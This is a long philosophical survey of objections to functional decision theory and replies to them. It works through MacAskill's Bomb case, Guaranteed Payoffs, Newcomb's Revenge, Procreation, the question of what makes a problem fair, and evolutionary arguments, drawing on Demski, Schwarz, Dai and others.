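An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left holds a live bomb, and if she takes it, the bomb will go off and she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to predict which box she would take. The predictor would put a bomb in Left if the prediction was Right, and leave Left empty otherwise. The predictor's error rate was only one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴). The predictor also left a note explaining that the prediction was Right, so the bomb went in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life and knows that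 she will never meet anyone again or face another choice that somebody has predicted.

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and take Right. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left, knowing that she will burn. She reasons that if her decision function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, so the predictor would not have put a bomb in the box and she would have saved $100. MacAskill thinks this recommendation is much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

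### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill says that FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he thinks any plausible decision theory should respect. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of how much utility each act would yield should take the act that yields the most. She doesn't need expected utility theory because she has no uncertain outcomes to weigh.

He expects the objection that a good Bayesian (someone who treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them on evidence) never gives an empirical claim a probability of 1. He replies that if a claim is part of the agent's evidence, she does give it a probability of 1, so whether she can be certain depends on what counts as evidence. He adds that a similar principle could require only near certainty. Suppose the agent would consider losing $1 billion as bad as burning to death. Then she does better to take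 Right as long as the probability of a bomb in Left is above one in ten million.

Near certainty is harder to reach than this suggests, because the predictor is so accurate. An agent who is sure that she takes Left should expect to find a bomb there only once in 10²⁴ times. If she would see a bomb that isn't there even once in a trillion times, then when she sees one, she should think it about a trillion times more likely to be an illusion than real. A principle that applies only when she is nearly certain there is a bomb wouldn't then require her to take Right.

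Less extreme numbers avoid this problem. One commenter on MacAskill's note suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the error rate. The commenter argued that people reason badly about tiny chances of terrible outcomes, so the horror of burning makes FDT look worse than it should. Suppose the predictor errs 1% of the time. Judged before the agent sees what is in the boxes, taking Left costs $10 on average and taking Right costs about $100, so an FDT agent takes Left. She still takes it if she sees the fine inside, and loses $1,000 when she could have lost $100. Most people will still see this as a mistake, though a less shocking one, so the horror may explain how strongly they react to Bomb but not which side they take.

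### The sum by the prior

Let ε be the predictor's error rate, and assume for now that she predicts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. An FDT agent's calculation then has the same form as in the blackmail case, where the $100 fee corresponds to the demand and D to the cost of exposure. On average, the output "Left" costs the agent ε × D, and the output "Right" costs the agent (1 − ε) × $100.

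So she takes Left when

D < $100 × (1 − ε)/ε

When ε is 10⁻²⁴, the right-hand side is about $10²⁶, roughly what the world economy would produce in a trillion years at its present size. If D is $1 billion, the expected loss from taking Left is 10⁻¹⁵ dollars. Someone who had faced this problem every second since the Big Bang and always taken Left would have had about one chance in two million of ever burning.

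FDT tells an agent to take Right, not Left, if the agent would give up any amount of money to avoid the smallest chance of burning. But people accept far larger risks of death for much less than $100, for instance when they cross a road to buy a coffee.

Once an agent updates on seeing the bomb, taking Left means losing D and taking Right means losing $100, and the predictor's accuracy no longer matters. As in the blackmail case, the sum that uses prior probabilities covers everyone who would take Left, but MacAskill is asking about the agent who sees the bomb.

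### Is she like a gambler who has lost?

Abram Demski, a defender of logical decision theories who commented on a draft of MacAskill's note, replies that Left is the optimal choice by the probabilities that define the problem. He thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a procedure that would predictably put agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do under that procedure. MacAskill describes Bomb from the point of view of someone who has already seen the bomb, but he also gives the predictor's failure rate, which implies that things could have gone otherwise. Demski compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then says the bet no longer looks rational.

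A MIRI staff member who writes as Vaniver and edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* made a similar comparison, saying that objecting to FDT because of Bomb is like calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

The agent in Bomb still has a choice, so neither comparison quite fits. The gambler can't take back his stake once the dice have fallen, and the passengers had to decide before take-off. The agent is more like a passenger at the gate who can see that a wing has come off and can change her ticket for $100. The comparisons do show that a disposition to take Left was a good bet. It is also true, as a defender could add, that the predictor offers such good odds only to people who won't back out, but the agent can see that she has already lost the bet.

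Demski also states the disagreement in terms of game theory. We can draw a decision problem as a tree of moves and chance events with a single player. A strategy is optimal if it has the highest expected payoff from the start of the tree. A stricter standard, subgame optimality, requires it to be the best from every later point as well. On Demski's account, FDT's advice meets the ordinary standard, and CDT's advice comes from insisting on the stricter one. This framing has the advantage that nobody has to suppose that a mathematical function returned something it doesn't. A person's view of counterpossibles therefore doesn't settle whether they should take Left or Right.

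Demski grants that CDT and EDT treat Bomb as the same problem as a plain choice between a bomb and a $100 fee, while FDT treats the two as radically different. So the disagreement is about whether two agents who have the same options, and are certain of the same results, can have reason to choose differently because of how they came to face the choice. MacAskill's principle implies that they can't. Demski would accept a version of the principle that applied only when the agent's prior also left no uncertainty.

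Some defenders appeal to how rare the case is. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) says that people who would take Left virtually never find themselves facing the bomb. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that rarity doesn't matter, because the agent knows what will happen if she takes Left.

He also gives an example in which the choice isn't rare. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates the agent to find out whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit, and wakes her only if he predicts that she would. He wakes 99.9% of people who would do this and 0.1% of people who wouldn't. An FDT agent who values being awake more than her leg therefore cuts it off. Nearly everyone who faces the choice would go through with it, so a defender can't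 say that the choice almost never arises. The case has the structure of Parfit's hitchhiker, except that nobody receives anything. If some readers would pay the driver but keep the leg, gratitude may be affecting their judgement about the hitchhiker.

### Avocado or hummus

MacAskill separately objects to evaluating choices by the prior, as Demski's reply does. Suppose an agent must choose between an avocado and a hummus sandwich. Her prior was that she prefers avocado, but she has since tasted both and has evidence that she prefers hummus. MacAskill says that avocado does best by her prior, and that FDT as he understands it would also recommend avocado, though she should obviously choose hummus. He also finds it striking that Yudkowsky and Soares never mention expected utility by the prior as a criterion in their paper. Demski explains that they concentrated on harder cases, where uncertainty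 about logic makes it unclear what that quantity is.

Demski replies to the sandwich example that the agent is choosing a policy, and a policy can respond to what she learns. Suppose her prior gives a 70% chance that she will turn out to prefer avocado, and she gets 1 unit of utility from the sandwich she prefers and 0 from the other. By the prior, "always take avocado" is worth 0.7, "always take hummus" is worth 0.3, and "taste both and take the one you prefer" is worth 1. Under the best policy by the prior, she therefore takes the hummus if she finds she likes it more. The formula in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper gives the same answer, because the agent sets the output of her function only for the observation she has made.

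This reply succeeds, and it also helps to explain why Bomb is different. The value of a policy π by the prior is

Σ P(x; π) · U(π(x), x)

The sum runs over each x the agent might observe, and π(x) is what she would do on observing x. What she would do with a sandwich has no effect on which one she turns out to like, so P(x; π) is the same for every policy. She can then choose the best response to each observation separately, which gives the same results as updating. In Bomb, the probability of seeing a bomb depends on what she would do if she saw one. It is 10⁻²⁴ if she would take Left and almost 1 if she would take Right. The best policy can therefore include a response that is worse for her after she has seen the bomb.

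It is less clear which prior she should use. Vaniver says that FDT agents do well from the "natural" starting point of a problem, not from every starting point. The description of Bomb supplies a natural starting point, but a real agent would have to decide how far back to go. If she went back to before she had heard of this predictor, she would also have to consider predictors who plant bombs for people who take Left.

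### A bet that Guaranteed Payoffs would forfeit

Vaniver's main argument is a case in which Guaranteed Payoffs itself looks bad. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, staking $2 against her $1. If she calls the toss correctly, she can collect her winnings or waive them. If she calls it wrongly, she can pay or refuse. The predictor pays her winnings only if he predicts that she would have paid if she had lost. The bet has no other effect on her life. She calls heads and the coin lands tails.

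Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to back out, since paying would cost her $1 and gain her nothing. But a predictor who foresees this won't pay her when she wins. If he never errs, an agent who pays her losses makes 50 cents on average and one who backs out makes nothing. If he is right with probability q, the first makes q − 0.5 dollars on average and the second makes 1 − q, so paying is the better policy when q is above 75%.

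This is a better argument than the plane crash. Half of the agents who would pay lose the toss, so the case doesn't depend on a freak event, and no one has to imagine burning to death. The bet also resembles bets between friends, which people do pay, though usually because they care about their reputation or about keeping their word, and this agent has neither motive. A defender of Guaranteed Payoffs can say that the predictor is rewarding a disposition to act irrationally, and that the loser who backs out acts rationally. Vaniver admits that the move from considering only the effects of one's act to considering everything connected with one's decision needs justification, and that the case for it hasn't been as compelling as it should be.

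Several other commenters pointed out that the hitchhiker who pays the driver once she is safe in the city also breaks Guaranteed Payoffs. So anyone who thinks she is rational to pay has to give up the principle or restrict it, even if it seems obviously right. MacAskill can keep it because he says that paying is the wrong act, although becoming a person who pays may be right.

### What does the simulation see?

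Stuart Armstrong, another commenter, complained that Bomb is underdefined, because the predictor both predicts what the agent will do and tells her the prediction. To predict what the agent would do after reading the note, the predictor has to simulate her reading it. But the predictor can't know whether the note is true until the simulation is done. MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent sees, and FDT's recommendation depends on it.

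Wei Dai worked through two possibilities. In the first, the simulation sees no bomb in Left, so it takes Left and the predictor leaves the box empty. An agent who does see a bomb can infer that the predictor made a mistake, and that her response to the bomb had no influence on the prediction. The best policy by the prior is then to take Left if it is empty and Right if Left holds a bomb, at an average cost of 10⁻²² dollars. On this reading, UDT recommends Right to an agent who sees a bomb, as would FDT, so the objection does not apply.

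A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) worked out a further problem with the note. Some agents would do the opposite of whatever the note said, so any truthful note to them would make the predictor wrong. If she errs only once in 10²⁴ predictions, whatever the agent's policy, then she can almost never leave a truthful note. If notes are that rare and appear independently of her prediction, the best policy, judged by prior probabilities, is to take Left when there is no note and Right when a note warns of a bomb.

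Now suppose that the simulation does see a bomb. FDT recommends Left, and the agent can't tell by looking whether she is the real person or the simulation. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues, as its main reply to MacAskill, that an FDT agent therefore doesn't take Left "in the full knowledge" that she will burn, since she may be the simulation, in which case her choice leads to an empty box.

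The essay compares Bomb to a case called *Identical Rooms*. An agent wakes in one of two identical white rooms, depending on the toss of a fair coin, and can take or leave a box. If the coin landed heads, the box holds $10,000, and if it landed tails, the box holds a $100 fine. She should take it, since it is worth $4,950 on average. Asking what she should do if the coin landed tails is no use, because she can't know whether it did. According to the essay, MacAskill asks that sort of question about the bomb.

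The chance that she is the simulation depends on which box she would take. If she would take Left, the simulation always sees a bomb and the real person sees one only once in 10²⁴ times, so she is almost certainly the simulation, as Armstrong noted. If she cares about the real person, she can then take Left for ordinary causal reasons, because doing so will almost certainly cause the predictor to leave the box empty. But if she would take Right, the real person almost always sees a bomb too, so the odds are about even. She should then take Right, for the same reason that a blackmailer's victim with even odds of being a simulation should pay. Each kind of agent can therefore justify what she would do anyway, so the argument gives an agent who takes Right no reason to change.

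The argument also requires her to care about the real person. Dai considers an agent who cares only about herself. This agent reasons that if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, because the simulation will end as soon as she chooses. If she is the real person, Left will burn her, so she takes Right. UDT can't represent her values, because its utility function is over possible histories of the world, and nothing in a history marks which person is "me". An agent following UDT therefore cares about her copies as much as herself. Dai thinks that humans plausibly have such selfish values, and that this may explain MacAskill's intuition. Dai is less worried about AI systems, since he sees no sense in building one with these values.

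Another commenter objected that, before she opened her eyes, even this selfish agent would have bound herself to take Left. Dai agreed, but said she could answer that she had made no such commitment. He didn't know how to reply to that unless somebody could show her values were mistaken. The commenter conceded that it would be rational for her to take Right.

Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point about self-interest, and adds that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious. The agent knows that she is conscious, so she knows that she isn't the simulation. A defender could answer that an accurate simulation would reproduce this reasoning and also conclude that it was the real person. It would, but its mistake doesn't show that the agent is wrong.

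Like the blackmailer, the predictor needn't simulate anyone. A commenter on the 2025 essay suggested that she might instead deduce the agent's choice by analysing the agent's brain. FDT still recommends Left in that case, but the agent no longer has any particular reason to think that she might be a simulation. One could reply that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person is itself conscious, but this claim is contested, and FDT's formula doesn't mention consciousness. Armstrong would take Left if the predictor had simulated him reading the note, but Right if she had used some other method and he knew what it was. His verdict depends on the possibility that he is the simulation, while FDT's depends only on the link between the prediction and the agent's decision function.

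### Bomb*

In July 2026 a writer sympathetic to FDT published a cleaner version called *Bomb\**, as part of a proposal to treat FDT as a theory of commitment. The predictor, Omega, is again long dead, and the agent is alone at the end of the universe with two transparent boxes. Right holds a glitter bomb, which would leave her with hours of cleaning. She can see that Left holds a live bomb. Omega predicted which box she would take on seeing a bomb in Left. He put a bomb in Left if he predicted she would take Right, and nothing if he predicted she would take Left. His failure rate in this situation is one in a trillion trillion.

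Since the agent can see into the boxes, she needn't trust a note. The case as stated also includes no simulation, so she has no special reason to think she might be one. She can't avoid the problem by taking Left only when it is empty, because Omega would foresee that she takes Right on seeing a bomb, and would put one in Left. The expected-value calculation using the prior probability is the same as before, with the hours of cleaning in place of the $100. An FDT agent takes Left if she would accept a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death to avoid the cleaning.

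If Omega predicts Left, he leaves the box empty and the agent never sees a bomb. He is then acting on what she would have done if she had seen one. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, argues that predictors who make counterfactual predictions like this make decision theory more like game theory. In its view, this explains why FDT can look irrational "in the odd branch", and the dispute is another form of the old one about paying blackmailers.

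This explains well why Left belongs to the best policy. Omega responds to the agent's whole policy, as an opponent in a game might, and her readiness to burn works like a threat that keeps the bomb out of the box. But this account doesn't show that she should carry out the threat once it has failed. Game theorists who insist on subgame optimality reject strategies that rely on threats a player would have no reason to carry out. By the time the agent in Bomb* sees the bomb, Omega has made his prediction and died, so taking Left can't deter him.

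## Do agents who follow FDT end up better off?

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that some of FDT's advice looks strange, and they defend the theory mainly by arguing that agents who follow it end up better off. They call this the argument from utility. In Transparent Newcomb, FDT agents nearly always find a million dollars in box B, while CDT and EDT agents nearly always find it empty. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from precommitment and from the value of information, but say that both arguments get their force from the argument from utility.

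They illustrate it with the example of a "beloved daughter". They think everybody would be glad to hear that she follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want out of life. If some other theory were the correct account of rationality, her parents might have to hide the decision theory textbooks in case she believed them and did worse as a result.

One-boxers have long asked two-boxers why, if they are so rational, they aren't rich. Two-boxers usually answer that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. That answer was easier to give when the main alternative to CDT was EDT, which seems to do badly in the smoking lesion. If neither theory gets the most utility in every problem, philosophers need another standard to decide between them, and two-boxers could appeal to dominance. Yudkowsky and Soares think FDT removes the need for another standard, because agents who follow it both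 one-box and smoke.

### Six ways to keep score

MacAskill agrees with the spirit of judging theories by results. But in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* he complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never settle on what they are measuring. He finds at least six measures in their paper:

- the utility that an agent who follows the theory gets over her lifetime
- the average she would get if she faced a given dilemma repeatedly
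- the utility she gets "in expectation", with no statement of when the expectation applies or whose probabilities it uses
- the utility a theory tends to produce in practice
- how well it does on a restricted class of "fair" dilemmas
- the utility she would get in situations other than her own, as when a blackmail victim considers scenarios in which nobody has threatened her

These measures can give different answers for the same case. Here are the results for Transparent Newcomb with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, assuming that FDT agents take both boxes when box B is empty.

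| | FDT agents | CDT agents |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if box B is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Payoff if box B is empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Chance that box B is full | 99% | 1% |
| Average payoff | $990,010 | $11,000 |

CDT agents do at least as well as FDT agents whatever box B contains, but far worse on average. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. A hospital can have better survival rates than its rival for both mild and severe cases but a worse rate overall, because a larger share of its cases are severe. We would normally excuse the hospital, since it didn't make its patients ill. But a defender of FDT won't excuse the two-boxers, since the predictor left box B empty because they were going to take both boxes.

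Schwarz prefers to compare agents who are in the same situation. A blackmail victim who pays does much better than one who refuses, and someone who sees a million dollars does better by taking both boxes. In a January 2019 comment, he agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population than purely selfish CDT agents. But he thought a somewhat more adequate test was which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He said selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test, though he added that he couldn't prove his test was the better one.

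Schwarz's test isn't neutral either. It holds fixed everything that an agent's act doesn't cause, so the best act is the one with the best effects, which CDT picks by definition. Bentham's Bulldog argues more generally that defenders of each theory can claim that its agents do best. FDT agents get the most of whatever utility depends on their decision algorithm, CDT agents get the most of what their acts cause, and EDT agents get the most of what one would expect on learning how they acted. MacAskill makes much the same point about the classic cases. Causal theorists already believe that two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, so it begs the question to tell them that FDT gets more expected utility there.

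Causal theorists accept that one-boxers usually leave with more money, so the argument from utility doesn't beg the question by starting from that fact. They deny that the fact shows one-boxing to be rational, because they think an agent can do badly through no fault in her reasoning.

Average results can also favour a theory for reasons that its rivals would all dismiss. Bentham's Bulldog claims that EDT agents tend to end up healthiest in the smoking lesion, because they are less likely to smoke and smokers are more likely to have the lesion. That is doubtful as it stands. If the lesion is equally common among each theory's followers, they all get cancer at the same rate, and EDT agents only miss out on smoking. But if the lesion also made people less likely to adopt EDT, EDT agents would be healthier on average, even though adopting EDT wouldn't make anyone healthier. A defender of FDT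 would call this a mere correlation, and so can't use average results as the final standard.

The argument about the daughter has a similar weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be "great news" to hear that she follows FDT, but EDT agents judge acts by their value as news, and FDT is meant to improve on EDT. MacAskill adds that what a parent should hope for depends on the facts. If his daughter might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she follows EDT. If he could see what was in the opaque box and she couldn't, he would hope that she follows CDT, because she would then take the extra $1,000. If people burned FDT agents at the stake, he would hope that she follows some other theory.

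MacAskill also doubts that any of the three theories is the best procedure for making decisions. A brain that tried to list every possible act and state of the world would take years over each choice. He relies on rough rules of thumb and is glad he does. The procedure that gets a person the most utility over her life is probably something similar.

### A choice that one's father also faced

Schwarz agrees that FDT agents fare better in one sense. Agents who would refuse blackmail receive fewer threats, and he agrees that it makes sense to count this benefit when it results from the agent's own dispositions. An engineer who wanted to build an agent with the highest lifetime utility would count it too. But Schwarz argues that such an engineer wouldn't choose FDT, because an FDT agent considers more than the effects of her own dispositions. She supposes that FDT in general gives a certain output,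 which changes what every other FDT agent does in the same situation.

His example is *Procreation*. A man is deciding whether to have a child, and knows that having one would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man wouldn't exist. So FDT recommends having the child.

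Schwarz gives no numbers, but we can add some. Let a good life be worth 100, a miserable life 10 and non-existence 0, and let m be the probability that the father's choice matches the son's. The son compares two outputs:

- If the output is "have a child", his father had one too with probability m, and the son exists and is miserable. This is worth 10m.
- If the output is "don't", his father had a child anyway with probability 1 − m, and the son exists and has a good life. This is worth 100(1 − m).

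The FDT agent has the child when 10m > 100(1 − m), or when m is above 10/11 (about 91%). If m is 95%, having the child is worth 9.5 and not having one is worth 5. A CDT agent in the same position reasons that he already exists, so he has no child and gets 100, while the FDT agent gets 10.

The case resembles blackmail, except that the father made his choice without predicting anything about his son. A blackmailer responds to his victim's disposition, so someone who became a refuser would receive fewer threats. If an engineer could choose the son's decision theory without changing the father's, the son would be just as likely to exist whichever theory she chose, and he would be better off with CDT. FDT is the better choice only if she has to choose one theory for both father and son.

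The same is true of the twin prisoner's dilemma. Two FDT agents do better than two CDT agents, but a CDT agent paired with somebody who cooperates regardless does best. Defenders of FDT who say that its followers do better in this case are comparing pairs. This is fair for twins who reason identically, since nobody can change one without changing the other. It looks odd for a father and son, because the father made his choice long ago and the son could have grown up to follow some other theory.

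A commenter on Schwarz's post replied in January 2019 that the case is impossible because no FDT agent could face it. If the father also had children to secure his own existence, then the grandfather must have faced the same choice, and so on back through the generations. Some first ancestor had no such reason to have children, so he would have avoided a miserable life by having none, and his descendants would not exist. And if the match between father and son were only probable, following FDT would still make the son's non-existence less likely, so FDT agents would still do better.

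Schwarz answered that he had always meant the match to be only probable, so the son could exist and do better by following CDT. He added that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in Procreation. The regress also requires every ancestor to have been right about his own father, but a man who wrongly believed his father followed FDT could have started the line.

### Newcomb's Revenge

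An engineer would also have to know what problems her agent was going to face. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz considers the suggestion that people should turn themselves into one-boxers before they know whether anyone will offer them the boxes. The argument is that the disposition makes a difference only in Newcomb problems, where one-boxers do better. Schwarz replies with a case in which it makes a difference outside Newcomb problems.

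In *Newcomb's Revenge*, an agent can take an opaque box alone or with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A demon has tried to detect what she would do in Newcomb's problem. The opaque box is empty if the demon found that she would take one box there, and holds a million dollars if it found that she would take both.

A reader asked Schwarz whether an FDT agent would one-box in Newcomb's problem and two-box in Newcomb's Revenge. Schwarz agreed that she would, and that everyone else would also take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. But in that case, agents disposed to one-box in Newcomb's problem get $1,000, while agents disposed to two-box in it get $1,001,000. He thinks neither case is more far-fetched, and concludes that we can't say which disposition pays better without more information about the world.

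### What makes a problem fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated a case like this. They mention a mind reader who gives a million dollars to anyone she predicts would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and grant that FDT agents lose in that case. They also grant that nobody can do best in every possible dilemma. One could invent "alphabetical decision theory", which tells people to take whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and imagine a predictor who pays only its followers.

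So they limit their claim to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in the dilemma at hand. The mind reader's problem isn't fair, because she pays people for how they would behave in a different problem. It would also be unfair to scan an agent's brain and punish her for following CDT. But they regard Newcomb's problem as fair, because the predictor responds only to whether the agent predictably one-boxes, not to how or why she does. They say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair dilemma in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

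Schwarz finds the two problems completely analogous. One demon pays people disposed to one-box in Newcomb's problem, and the other pays people disposed to two-box. Bentham's Bulldog also says Newcomb's problem is unfair, because it makes the contents of a box depend on the agent's judgement about a decision problem.

In Newcomb's problem, though, the predictor responds to what the agent does with the boxes in front of her, whereas in Newcomb's Revenge nothing she does with the boxes is linked to whether the million is there. A defender of FDT can point to this difference without mentioning FDT, so it isn't arbitrary. But causal theorists will ask why it should matter, since in their view what she does with the boxes doesn't affect whether the million is there in either problem.

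In his referee report, Schwarz traced the disagreement to the words "depends on" in the definition of a fair problem. If they refer to evidence, EDT will often do better than FDT on fair problems. If they refer to what would happen if the agent acted differently, causal theorists will deny that Newcomb's problem is fair. The outcome also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz could vaguely see a third reading on which FDT agents get more utility in many fair problems, but he thought it was peculiar and tailored to FDT.

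Suppose we tailor the definition of fairness to FDT, and call a problem fair when the agent's expected payoff depends only on her policy for that problem. A theory that tells her to choose the policy with the highest expected payoff can't lose on such problems, provided she knows which problem she faces. FDT would then win all fair problems by definition, much as CDT agents do best in a given situation by definition. This would give people a reason to accept FDT only if they already thought that fair problems, so defined, were the right test.

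Even the informal definition of fairness is hard to apply to a game that Yudkowsky and Soares describe in a footnote. A referee has a copy of a particular FDT agent and punishes anyone who does the same as the copy. The FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent might win. Yudkowsky and Soares feel that the game is unfair to the FDT agent, and that we should compare her result with how a CDT agent does against a copy of himself. But they know of no principled way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent one that is unfair to another. They say their theory still needs a simple formal test of fairness. MacAskill objects that if nobody can define a class of problems or show that it is interesting, then FDT doing best on that class is a pretty weak argument for it.

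### Scoring policies on a game tree

Demski proposes to avoid defining fairness by measuring expected utility by the prior, as he did when he defended taking the bomb. In a comment on MacAskill's critique, he explains that FDT was an umbrella term for several related theories and that its vagueness was partly deliberate. He thinks UDT is a clearer illustration, because the claim that UDT gets the most utility then means that its policy has the highest expected utility by the prior. Anyone can check this claim exactly for single-player extensive-form games, which are game trees with one player. Demski says the claim doesn't yet cover games with several players or agents who are uncertain about logic.

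The measure gives a definite answer about Newcomb's Revenge. Suppose an agent thinks that she will face Newcomb's problem with probability n and Newcomb's Revenge with probability r, and that neither the predictor nor the demon ever errs. She takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, and has to choose a policy for Newcomb's problem:

- If she would one-box in it, she expects n × $1,000,000 + r × $1,000.
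- If she would two-box in it, she expects n × $1,000 + r × $1,001,000.

One-boxing is better when n, the probability of Newcomb's problem, is more than about 1.001 times r, the probability of Newcomb's Revenge. An updateless agent who thought the two problems equally likely would therefore take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and so would an FDT agent whose graph linked the demon's finding to her decision function. Schwarz assumes that FDT agents are one-boxers, but this is true only if they think Newcomb's problem is more likely than Newcomb's Revenge.

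Because the theory's followers adjust to whichever demon they expect, this answers the charge that they predictably do worse. But it makes the theory's advice about Newcomb's problem depend on how common vengeful demons are. Few people who find one-boxing obvious think they need to estimate this first.

Drawing the tree also settles part of the dispute in advance. In an ordinary game tree, chance events have fixed odds that don't depend on what the player does later. If we draw the contents of box B as a chance event, two-boxing is the best policy. To make one-boxing the best policy, we have to draw the prediction as one of the player's own moves, which she can't tell apart from her later choice of boxes. Her policy then fixes both moves. A causal theorist will say that the prediction was somebody else's act, and that this tree describes a different problem. Procreation is harder still, because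 the father is plainly another person. If we draw him and his son as one player, we assume that their choices match, which is what Schwarz objects to.

### Would evolution favour FDT?

One can ask which kinds of agent would spread if they competed, instead of arguing about which problems should count. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explores how FDT differs from CDT and EDT in this setting, and what it implies for the behaviour of FDT agents and of humans.

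A simple model shows what can affect the outcome of such a competition. Agents meet in pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma, and each gets a signal of which theory the other follows. FDT agents cooperate with anyone who appears to follow FDT and defect against everyone else, while CDT agents always defect.

Suppose that cooperating costs an agent c and gives her partner b, that the signal is right with probability q, and that a share x of the population follows FDT. The average payoffs are

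FDT: x · q · (b − c) − (1 − x)(1 − q) · c

CDT: x · (1 − q) · b

When nearly everyone follows FDT, FDT agents do better than CDT agents if q is above b/(2b − c), where q is the probability of correctly identifying whether a partner follows FDT, b is what the partner gains from cooperation, and c is what the cooperator gives up. If b is twice c, q has to be above two-thirds. When FDT agents are rare, they mostly meet CDT agents and lose c each time they mistake one for an FDT agent. With q at 0.9 and b still twice c, they do better only if they make up more than an eighth of the population, so a few FDT agents in a population of CDT agents would die out.

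The model doesn't depend on how FDT agents reason. The same formulas apply to creatures with no decision theory that cooperate with anyone who seems to carry a certain mark, which biologists call the green-beard effect. The model supports the claim that conditional cooperators can spread when they recognise each other, but it is much weaker evidence for FDT as a theory of rational choice. The result also depends on the game. In a population whose members often faced Newcomb's Revenge and never Newcomb's problem, agents disposed to two-box in Newcomb's problem would spread.

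Schwarz agrees that situations like blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma have come up often in our evolutionary history, but he thinks evolution could have dealt with them by changing what people want. Suppose the agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma cares about her twin's money as much as her own. Cooperating raises their combined payoff from $1,001,000 to $2,000,000 if the twin cooperates, and from $2,000 to $1,001,000 if the twin defects. So a CDT agent with these preferences cooperates whatever she expects her twin to do. Similarly, a blackmail victim who follows CDT but has enough pride refuses to give in. To build a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would make it follow CDT and care about what happens to others. It would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise.

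### Newcomb's problem in ordinary life

Yudkowsky and Soares think that Newcomblike problems are common, because people constantly predict each other and reason in similar ways. In one of their examples, ten people each decide whether to pay $1,000 to enter a voting booth, and each gets $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If they all follow FDT and know this about each other, each sees that the others will reason as she does, so they all vote. Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT agents would stay at home unless they already expected the others to vote. So CDT agents can fail here because they lack confidence in each other, but unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, none of them gains by staying at home when the others vote.

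In April 2023 a commenter on Schwarz's post about Newcomb's Revenge argued that the two demons aren't equally likely, citing a 2014 essay in which Soares holds that Newcomblike problems are the norm. People often judge someone's character before deciding whether to trust her with money or power. She does best if she really is trustworthy and forgoes what she could gain by betrayal. People rarely reward someone for being the sort who would betray a trust.

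The commenter is surely right that trust is more common than revenge of this kind, and the judge of character needn't be very accurate. If someone gains T from being trusted and loses c by honoring that trust, she does better by being trustworthy when the judge is right with probability above T/(2T − c), the same formula as in the simple model above. When T is ten times c, this threshold is only about 53%.

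Schwarz replied by asking how much of the case for FDT depends on simplistic assumptions about utility. He agreed that Newcomblike problems might be common if people cared only about money, pleasure or years in prison. But real people also care about each other, integrity, their reputation and punishing unfair offers. A CDT agent who cares about keeping her word will keep it, so CDT and FDT agents will act the same way in most everyday cases of trust. For them to act differently, the agent must have no such concerns, never expect to deal with the same people again, and be judged by someone whose opinion depends on her decision function and not just on her accent or her past.

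Yudkowsky and Soares give another example, in which concern for others doesn't help. Getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to an agent and will take a few dozen trips to the gym, while skipping a session is worth $1,000 to her. They say a CDT agent always skips, because going today is neither necessary nor sufficient to make her go next week. An FDT agent goes, because she sees that next week's decision will be much like today's. A causal theorist can answer that going today helps form a habit, which is an ordinary effect of going. FDT would have an advantage only for a person who forms no habits and makes the same decision afresh each week.

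Schwarz nevertheless concedes that in a world like ours, purely selfish people might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT. But he doesn't think this shows that a selfish person who has received a blackmail threat should refuse to pay.

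## Can a good disposition lead to an irrational act?

Schwarz thinks that a selfish person might do better over her life by following FDT, and also that she should pay once a blackmailer has threatened her. These views are consistent if a disposition can be good to have but irrational to act on, and many of FDT's critics think it can be. They think FDT describes what kind of agent to be, while CDT and EDT describe which act is rational.

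In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill puts this in terms of a distinction from moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness, the standard that makes a choice right or wrong, and a decision procedure, the method a person uses to choose. In chess, the standard of success is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would lose to one who followed rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out early. Somebody who becomes convinced of utilitarianism may even do less good, because other people notice that she treats them as means to an end.

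MacAskill reads Yudkowsky and Soares as mostly asking which procedure would get an agent the most utility over her life, and then judging acts by whether they conform to it. Rule consequentialists similarly hold that the right act is the one the best set of rules requires, even when another act would have better results. CDT and EDT instead judge acts directly, so MacAskill finds it odd to compare them with FDT as if they were rivals.

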